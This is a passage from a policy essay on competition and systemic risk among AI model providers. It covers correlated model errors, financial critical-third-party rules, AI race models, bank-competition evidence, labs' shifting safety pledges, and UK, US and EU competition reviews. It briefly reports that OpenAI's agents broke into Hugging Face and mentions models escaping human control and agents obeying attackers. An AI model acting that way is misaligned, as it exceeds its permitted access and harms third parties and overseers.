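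Models also tend to agree on questions without a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. A bank that asks several models what could go wrong with an investment might likewise get the same few ideas from each.

None of these experiments measured losses at banks, and models' errors may be more alike on exam questions than in lending, where each bank has its own data and can fine-tune its model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence from closer to practice. It examined older commercial services for classifying text, images and speech. Every available service failed on some of the same inputs, and improvements to individual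 services rarely made these shared failures less common.

If five lenders use independent models that each wrongly reject 10 percent of creditworthy applicants, a creditworthy applicant will be rejected by all five once in 100,000 cases. If the lenders all use the same model, this will happen once in ten cases.

Having more providers therefore protects users against some failures better than others. It protects them well when one company releases a bad software update, goes bankrupt or suddenly raises its prices. It helps with a cloud failure only if the providers use different clouds. It helps least with shared blind spots, because the leading laboratories train similar models on similar data. The number of providers is a poor measure of diversity unless someone also checks what the providers share.

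### Why everyone may choose the same model

A shared model can leave its users worse off even if it never breaks down. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, proves this for hiring. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, just as farmers in a monoculture all plant the same crop.

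Suppose two banks each want to hire one analyst. One of the three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. Each bank's interviewers rank the excellent applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent, and the two banks' interviewers make their mistakes independently. A commercial model does slightly better, ranking the excellent applicant first 55 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 20 percent. A coin toss decides which bank chooses first.

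If both banks use their interviewers, the bank that chooses first hires the excellent applicant half the time. When it misses her, the other bank has a 65 percent chance of ranking her above the remaining candidate: 50 percent for ranking her first, plus half of the 30 percent for ranking her second, because the person ranked above her may be the one who has just been hired. One of the banks therefore gets her with a probability of

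0.50 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 82.5 percent.

If both banks use the model, they work down the same list. One of them hires the excellent applicant whenever the model ranks her first or second, which is 80 percent of the time. The model is more accurate than either group of interviewers, but the banks do worse with it because the second bank no longer judges the applicants independently.

Each bank nonetheless has good reason to use the model. When both banks use interviewers, each has a 41.25 percent chance of getting the excellent applicant. If one bank switches to the model, its chance rises to 44.4 percent and the other bank's falls to 39.6 percent. The other bank can then raise its chance to 40 percent by switching too. Both end up at 40 percent, which is less than they started with, and neither can gain by being the only one to switch back.

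The numbers are invented, but Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same problem arises for a broad class of ranking errors. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever its competitor does, even though the two firms would hire better people if both kept their own evaluators. This happens only when the algorithm's accuracy falls within a certain range. In the example, if the model ranked the excellent applicant first or second 90 percent of the time, both banks would be better off sharing it. The case against a common model is therefore weaker when that model is much better than the alternatives, which is also when customers are most likely to converge on it.

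Applicants may view a shared hiring algorithm more favourably than employers do. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many employers and found that a shared algorithm generally leads to worse hires but gets more applicants their first choice of job. In the résumé experiment by Kim and colleagues, the simulated hiring market behaved much as the theory of monoculture predicts. Since even models from different companies make similar mistakes, firms that use different models can still suffer some of the harm of sharing one, while each believes it has made an independent choice.

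Regulators cannot get a diverse system just by asking each bank to choose its supplier carefully, because careful banks would tend to choose the same one.

### Rules triggered by dependence

Financial regulators can now supervise a supplier directly if enough of the financial system relies on it. The AI Act can also take the number of a model's users into account, but the financial rules do not depend on capability and would apply equally to software without AI.

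Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks to consider, before signing a contract for an important service, whether they could easily replace the supplier and whether they already depend on it for other services. Banks must also have a plan for leaving the supplier and keep a register of their technology contracts. The European supervisory authorities combine these registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect the whole financial system. They look at how many institutions use a supplier, how important those institutions are, what they use it for and how hard it would be to replace.

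A supplier that the authorities designate as critical gets a lead overseer, which can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. The recommendations are not binding, but if the supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat may be hard to carry out, because the authorities designate suppliers that banks cannot easily do without.

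The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", under a 2023 law and detailed rules from November 2024. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and three financial regulators oversee them together. Designated companies must map the resources behind their services, manage risks in their own supply chains, test how they would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. Banks remain responsible for their own contracts and contingency plans.

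The first UK designations came in July 2026. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* lists the four companies, which are cloud or regional units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. The Treasury added five more suppliers in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are also among the 19 companies on the EU's first list, from November 2025.

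Google therefore comes under both regimes because of its cloud business, not because banks use its models. OpenAI and Anthropic were on neither the EU's first list nor the UK's. The Bank of England said in 2025 that suppliers of AI models could become critical third parties as banks came to rely on them more. In the meantime, the regimes may cover some models indirectly. For example, a bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud contracts with Microsoft, which must manage risks in its own supply chain.

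Designating a model provider would help more with outages than with correlated errors, because the rules mainly cover keeping services running and restoring them when they stop. If a model were always available but misjudged the same borrowers at every bank, the error would be easier to miss than an outage, and no single supplier could fix it if its competitors' models shared it.

These regimes do little harm to competition, because their duties depend on how many important customers a supplier has. A newcomer with three small banks as clients pays nothing towards supervision. However, banks might treat designation as a sign of regulatory approval and prefer designated suppliers, so the UK rules forbid a company to suggest that its designation means the regulators endorse it.

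Neither regime makes the market less concentrated, because neither limits a supplier's market share or requires banks to use several models. But supervision can make each supplier less likely to fail. If it cut the risk in the 100-bank example from 2 percent to 1 percent a year, the average number of banks affected would fall from two to one, even if all of them stayed with a single model. With the risk still at 2 percent, moving to five models would leave the average at two, but it would be much rarer for all the banks to be affected at once, provided the models really were different.

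## Whether competition makes developers take more risk

In the example of the 100 banks, every model had a 2 percent chance of failing each year, whether the banks used one model or five. Competition might change that chance. If five rival providers cut their testing to keep up with each other, and each model's chance of failure rose to 5 percent, an average of five banks a year would be in trouble instead of two. Economists and AI researchers have modeled how this could happen, and the history of banking provides something closer to a test of whether it does.

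### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

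A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The model's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

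s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.3, and the chance rises to 70 percent. Each of the five is unlikely to win anyway, so it gives up little by risking a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With the same values of e and μ, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

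| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.5, since the runner-up would have to drop every precaution to draw level. With a lead of 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. The average lead shrinks as teams join, from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five. AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, so the real market is probably closest to the bottom row.

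Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 10), the chance falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that only the winner gets anything. In the current market, second place is valuable: Anthropic leads in business spending on API access, but OpenAI still receives nearly a third of it. A valuable second place has an effect like that of lower enmity, e. Halving e to 0.5 in the top row reduces the risk from 70 to 40 percent with five teams, and from 25 percent to zero with two. The winner-take-all assumption fits better if the best internal model gives its owner a permanent lead, the possibility that Korinek and Vipra raised. The race model also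 assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is wrong wherever customers pay for reliability.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But under the US merger guidelines, a merger between two leading developers would almost certainly be presumed to harm competition.

### Cheaper computing and subsidies

Governments can also influence a race through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer with 60 percent of the total performance wins 60 percent of the time. Safety work improves the odds of avoiding a disaster, but higher performance can worsen them because a more capable model may be harder to control. The parameter θ measures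 the strength of this effect. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer does more safety work.

Suppose that performance and the results of safety work both grow with the square root of computing. Prices fall, and a developer buys four times as much computing for each. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2 to the power θ. If the odds were 9 to 1, a 10 percent risk, the outcome depends on θ:

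- At θ = 0.5 the odds improve to 12.7 to 1, and the risk falls to 7 percent.
- At θ = 1 nothing changes.
- At θ = 2 the odds worsen to 4.5 to 1, and the risk rises to 18 percent.

Developers would also change how they divide their computing, but Jensen and colleagues find the same turning point when they allow for that. With identical developers, cheaper computing lowers safety whenever θ is greater than the ratio of two numbers that measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing. In the example the ratio is 1. Researchers know much less about how safety responds to computing than about how performance does, so it is hard to say whether θ is above or below the ratio in the actual industry.

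A subsidy for one developer can also lower safety. When θ is fairly high, a modest subsidy mostly increases performance, for the same reason that a general price cut does. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because it puts the recipient so far ahead that nobody else can compete. The recipient can then spend on safety without fear of losing. In the model, the government can bring the risk as close to zero as it likes, but only by creating what is in effect a monopoly. The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed size. A developer that wanted a more powerful model for its own sake would still use some of its computing for performance even without rivals.

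If performance makes safety much harder, a subsidy that brings a follower closer to the leader encourages both to invest less in safety. Publicly funded computing for smaller companies, one of the remedies for concentration proposed in Korinek and Vipra's summary, could have this effect if the recipients were close to the frontier. If θ is low, meaning that performance makes safety only slightly harder, developers are willing to invest in safety, and closing the gap can reduce risk.

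Even a subsidy for the more careful developer can backfire, because its rival may cut safety to keep up, by more than the careful developer adds. Jensen and colleagues find that such a subsidy is reliably better than one for the rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and no developer except the winner can cause a disaster.

These results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they are patterns that have not been proved to hold in general. The model also keeps the number of developers fixed, so it cannot show what happens when cheap computing attracts new companies. Attracting them is the main reason a competition authority would want computing to be cheap.

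### What competition did to banks

Banking offers evidence on whether competition increases risk-taking, because thousands of banks have failed and governments have repeatedly changed how much competition banks face. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley asked why US bank failures surged in the 1980s, half a century after the government began to insure deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with their money, so its owners can gamble at the insurer's expense. Keeley argued that owners had long avoided such gambles because limits on new banks made a banking licence, or charter, valuable, and an owner whose bank failed would lose it. In his account, charters lost value as those limits were removed, so owners had less to lose by taking risks.

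Suppose a bank has $20 million of its owners' money and can make a bet that gains $30 million or loses $50 million with equal probability. If the bet fails, the owners lose their $20 million and the insurer pays the other $30 million, so on average the owners gain $5 million. If the bank also has a charter worth $40 million in future profits, failure would cost the owners $60 million. They would then lose $15 million on average, so they refuse the bet. If competition cuts the charter's value below $10 million, the bet becomes attractive again.

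Keeley found that large US banks with a high market value relative to their assets, a sign of market power, held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits. Uninsured depositors evidently thought these banks were safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that this account leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges more interest, which pushes borrowers towards riskier projects. For example, a business might borrow $100 and choose between a project that returns $120 for certain and one that returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business $15 and the risky one $12.50 on average, so it chooses the safe one. At 15 percent, the safe project leaves $5 and the risky one $7.50 on average, so it chooses the risky one, and the bank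 is repaid only half the time.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two sides in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). Competition lowers interest rates, which makes borrowers safer but also shrinks the income from good loans that covers the losses on bad ones. In their model, bank failures typically become rarer as the first few competitors enter a concentrated market, then more common again once competition is intense.

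Comparisons between countries have not settled whether competition makes banking crises more likely. Thorsten Beck, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found fewer crises where banking was more concentrated. But they also found that banking systems were more fragile where regulation restricted competition, so concentration was not the same as a lack of competition. Klaus Schaeck, Martin Čihák and Simon Wolfe (2009) studied 45 countries and found fewer crises where banks competed more, measuring competition by how much banks' revenues changed with their costs. Countries differ in many other ways that affect crises, which limits what either study can prove.

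Studies of changes within the United States give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017), Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin used the fact that states lifted their bans on out-of-state banks at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. When a state let in banks from another state, its banks closer to that state faced a larger increase in competition than those farther away. They found that more competition made banks riskier and lowered their profits and the value of their charters, as Keeley's argument predicts.

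Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck found a similar pattern in data from a century earlier, in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (2022). Founding a national bank took at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. When a census put a town just over 6,000, the requirement doubled for new banks, while existing banks could carry on as before. Where the requirement stayed lower, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risk and failed more often.

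On this evidence, Keeley has the stronger case, at least for American banks. But the extra lending was a real benefit, and a regulator who kept competitors out to protect stability would have given it up.

### Duties and subsidies that grow with size

After the 2008 crisis, regulators began to require more capital of the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on their size, complexity, links to other institutions, business across borders and how hard they would be to replace. A bank with a high enough score must fund an extra 1 to 3.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets with shareholders' money. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets would need another $5 billion if it moved from the 2 percent band to the 2.5 percent band.

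This surcharge is about as close as regulation has come to both limiting market concentration and managing systemic risk. Unlike a flat compliance cost, it exempts new banks, and it rises as a bank grows and its failure becomes more dangerous. Markus Behn and Alexander Schramm (2021) compared large corporate loans by designated banks with those by other banks, and found that the reforms shifted the designated banks' lending towards safer borrowers without reducing it overall.

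The surcharge partly offsets an advantage that governments created. If lenders expect a government to rescue a bank that is too big to fail, they charge it less interest. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this implicit subsidy was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest US banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The subsidy rewards size and weakens the caution that Keeley saw in banks with market power, because an owner who expects a rescue has less to lose.

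AI developers resemble Keeley's banks only in part. They have no insured depositors, and their investors can see that they may lose everything. But like a bank, a developer can lose no more than it is worth, so other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer with large expected profits has more to lose than one near bankruptcy and should therefore be more careful. Unlike banks, developers are also racing each other, so one that waits three months may lose its lead, while a bank that waits that long to make a loan loses only that loan.

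Another difference is that capital can absorb a bank's losses after they occur, but no amount of it can undo the harm from a model that has helped someone build a biological weapon. A surcharge for AI would therefore have to fund prevention. It would also have to be based on something other than size, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Researchers can count bank failures, but they cannot yet compare rates of catastrophe between AI markets with two developers and those with five.

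### Safety policies that depend on competitors

The most direct evidence from AI developers is in their own safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

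In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. They found that at least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, measured risk relative to competitors' models in some way. Some did so only implicitly. For example, Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so a similar model from a rival could keep Meta's below the threshold.

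The reasoning behind the clauses is that one company's safeguards add little protection when a competitor's model lacks them. Williams and colleagues think this reasoning holds only under conditions that often aren't met. A terrorist may not know that the competitor's model is more helpful, may find it hard to use, or may gain from using both models. Accidents such as bad medical advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second just like it raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2 percent. The company must also judge its competitor's safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to find them weak.

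OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival limits how far its safety standards can fall. If every developer made and kept that promise, none could become the least careful. But if one capable developer makes no such promise, all the others may lower their standards to just above its level.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

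Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most states from stealing a model, are now recommendations. Two commitments to delay remain, both for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model is well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. The first commitment resembles the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its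 lead.

The company gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME (quoted in Semafor) that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that there was little political support in Washington for regulation, and that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

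Competition does not explain all of that. A monopolist would have the same trouble with ambiguous tests and security standards that are impossible to meet. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise also has a reason to blame its rivals.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Still, they came to see the new policy more favourably than at first, because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break under pressure. They also value its new public risk reports, although Anthropic still mostly grades itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes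 that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

The fear that others would follow had some basis. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. This is good evidence that competition affects what developers promise, but weaker evidence that it affects what they do. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and acknowledged in its policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

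Both leading developers did slow down later that year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in the run-up to August, the company paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and after early signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

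Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model without such an incident. Its chief executive announced in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had put off pre-training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that the delay is substantial because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

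The simplest race model, in which the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead over a rival allows, does not predict such delays when the rival is close. They fit better with a market where second place is still very valuable and a serious accident would badly hurt the developer. But the delays lasted weeks rather than years, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an internationally coordinated slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the petition says that competitive pressure keeps any single company from slowing down alone.

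## How competition authorities have treated foundation models

Competition authorities exist to protect rivalry, including the rivalry that makes it hard for one AI company to slow down alone. Since 2023, the authorities in London, Washington and Brussels have examined foundation models, mostly asking who owns, funds and supplies the developers. They have left the dangers of the models to other parts of government, usually because they had little legal choice.

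### The UK review

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of foundation models in May 2023 and consulted more than 70 developers, business customers, academics and others. In its first report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA left safety, security, privacy and copyright to ministers and other regulators because its mandate covers only competition and consumer protection.

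The CMA proposed seven principles for the market, which Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick* lists as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Access means that developers can get computing power, data and expertise without undue restrictions. Burges Salmon's *CMA report on proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets* describes diversity as including both open and closed business models, and flexibility as letting customers switch models or use several. The principles are not binding, and none is a safety standard, though accountability makes developers and the businesses that deploy their models answerable for what the models tell consumers.

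The first report discusses safety for about a page. The CMA lists misinformation, bias, misalignment and misuse for fraud as risks, and accepts that competition might not lead companies to invest enough in safety, in which case other regulation may be needed. It gives open models as an example of a conflict between competition and safety. They may be important for competition, but criminals can use them to write more convincing scams, and safety measures are hard to maintain once anyone can change the model. The CMA says regulation might be needed to balance the two aims, but that a detailed assessment is beyond the scope of its review. It also warns that overly burdensome rules could concentrate the market.

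By April 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more worried. Its chief executive said in a press release, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." The CMA's update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), maps more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The count reflects how far these companies reach but not how much they control, because a small investment counts the same as a deal that supplies all of a developer's computing.

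The CMA saw three connected risks in these links. Companies that control chips, computing power or data could withhold them from rival developers. Companies that control office software, phones or search engines could steer customers to their own models. A partnership could protect an established company from a developer that might otherwise have competed with it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will Big Tech dominate AI* sums up these concerns as "all about vertical integration". The update also reduced the principles to six and made the freedom to switch models part of the principle of choice.

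The CMA repeated that safety was not directly within its remit, but it took more of a position than before. It argued that open and closed models both carry risks, and said it would be concerned if the market stopped sustaining open models and customers had less choice as a result. It wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. It pointed out that having several suppliers makes the economy more resilient, which means competition can also reduce systemic risk in the financial sense.

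The CMA also argued that safety and competition can reinforce each other, because rules that make models more reliable give customers the confidence to buy them, and competition gives companies a reason to improve safety and accuracy. This is convincing for faults that customers notice. For example, a law firm that catches a model inventing court cases can switch providers. The argument is much less convincing for harm to outsiders, because victims of a terrorist attack carried out with a model's help were never customers who could leave.

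The timetable for the CMA's review ends in April 2024, though the CMA says it still monitors AI markets. Under a 2024 law, it can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose rules of conduct. It gave Google's search business this status in October 2025. The designation covers the answers that foundation models write in search results, but not the separate Gemini assistant.

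### Three partnerships and the limits of merger law

The CMA followed up its concerns by reviewing three of the largest partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In each case it decided that it had no power to intervene, so it did not rule on whether the partnership harmed competition.

Under UK merger law, the CMA can rule on a deal's effect on competition only if the deal meets three conditions. First, one company must gain at least material influence over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. A move from material influence to de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy, or from either level to full legal control also counts. Second, at the time of the two Anthropic cases, the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product in the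 UK. Third, the CMA must normally refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of its completion or of the main facts becoming public, whichever is later.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Control | Turnover and share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | left open | neither test met |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | no material influence | turnover test not met, share left open |
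| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | material influence since 2019, no de facto control | left open |

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and become its main cloud supplier. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon also had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA did not decide whether these ties amounted to material influence, because Anthropic was too small in the UK. Its turnover there was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product of which the two companies together supplied at least a quarter.

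The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did decide the question of influence, finding that Google had too little over Anthropic for merger law to apply. Google held non-voting shares, had no seat on Anthropic's board and had consultation rights that other investors shared. Anthropic also got computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. The CMA read a large volume of the companies' internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google. Anthropic had kept this independence by relying on Amazon as well as Google.

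OpenAI was much more dependent on one partner. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion and had for years been its only supplier of computing power. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to join him. Within days he was reinstated and most of the board was leaving. The CMA investigated whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control.

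In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA found that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before Sam Altman's dismissal became public, and OpenAI's own executives and staff did much to make the board reinstate him. OpenAI had since raised money from other investors, and in January 2025, during the investigation, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply computing power. The CMA still found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence", and added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

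The CMA could not act on Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI because that influence dated from 2019. The agency had not thought the first investment worth investigating then, when OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK, and the deadline had passed by the time OpenAI mattered commercially. The turnover test used in the Anthropic cases has a similar weakness, because it measures how large a company was the year before. Two years after its UK turnover fell short of £70 million, Anthropic was one of the two leading providers in the world.

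Parliament has partly fixed this. Since January 2025 the CMA can also review a deal if one company has at least 33 percent of the supply of a product in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, as long as the other company has a link to the UK. The two companies no longer need to sell the same thing. Amazon might well meet this test through its cloud business, though the CMA would still have to show material influence. The general turnover threshold rose to £100 million at the same time.

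TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics saw political pressure behind the Microsoft decision. The government had been urging regulators to support economic growth, and in January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. Despite the awkward timing, the reasons in the decision hold up fairly well. OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft, which gave up its remaining right of first refusal over new computing capacity in October 2025. OpenAI's need for more computing power than one supplier could easily provide probably did more to loosen the partnership than any regulator did.

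Safety played no part in any of the three decisions, even where the facts under review were relevant to it. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman had a mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and most of its members left after the dispute. The CMA examined how this affected Microsoft's control of OpenAI's commercial policy, but not whether the new board would supervise safety as well as the old one. In the Google case, it checked whether any trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked for Google. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and is meant to keep the company to its public mission.

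The CMA could hardly have done more, because it has to judge mergers by their effect on competition. Ministers have a separate power to block or put conditions on deals that threaten national security, and companies must notify them of many acquisitions in AI. Ministers could use this power to stop a hostile government from buying a stake in a developer. But it applies only to deals, so they could not use it against a developer that became careless under the same owners.

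### The US study and the joint statement

The Federal Trade Commission examined the same three partnerships without having to establish control, because US law lets it order companies to provide information for a study even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. It sent orders to the five companies in January 2024 and published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

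The developers have to spend much of this money on their investor's cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which must then buy $3 billion of cloud services that cost $1.5 billion to provide. The cloud company earns $1.5 billion on those services, so even if the developer fails and the shares become worthless, it loses only $2.5 billion. A pension fund that invested the same $4 billion would lose all of it. The cloud companies can therefore afford to pay more for a stake than other investors can, which helps explain why the developers ended up with these partners.

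The FTC's staff also found that the cloud companies could, to varying degrees, see their partners' intellectual property, finances and customer usage. The staff said that because each cloud company also develops its own models, it could use this information to compete with the developers it funds. They recommended monitoring this exchange of information, the partnerships' effect on other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and the cost to OpenAI and Anthropic of switching cloud providers.

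All three points concern competition. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the study did not require any changes. Ferguson (2025) supported part of the report and dissented from part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, where he wrote that AI could drive innovation and growth. He became the agency's chairman a few days later.

Unlike a pure competition authority, the FTC has some power over safety because it can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It could, for example, sue a developer that falsely advertised its model as safe for children. The CMA noted in 2023 that the FTC can also make companies destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. The partnership study was not about these issues.

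In July 2024, while the FTC was working on its study, it issued a joint statement on competition in AI with the US Department of Justice, the European Commission and the CMA. The statement lists much the same three risks as the CMA's update and sets out the principles of fair dealing, interoperability (products from different companies working together) and choice. It gave the authorities no new powers, and each remained free to make its own decisions under its own law.

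Safety appears in the statement mainly as a possible excuse for limiting interoperability. The four authorities promised to examine closely any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices in privacy or security. Their suspicion is reasonable because a company that wants to keep rivals out will rarely admit it if it can cite security instead. But some of these claims are true, since giving an AI agent access to a phone's messages and payments increases the harm it can do if it follows an attacker's instructions. A competition authority needs outside expertise to tell a real danger from a pretext. The authorities did not say in the statement when developers may cooperate on safety.

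### Cloud and AI in EU law

The European Commission also concluded that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was not a merger. EU merger law requires lasting control, a stricter test than the UK's "material influence". Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control and that the Commission would look instead at whether the exclusive terms of the deal restricted competition.

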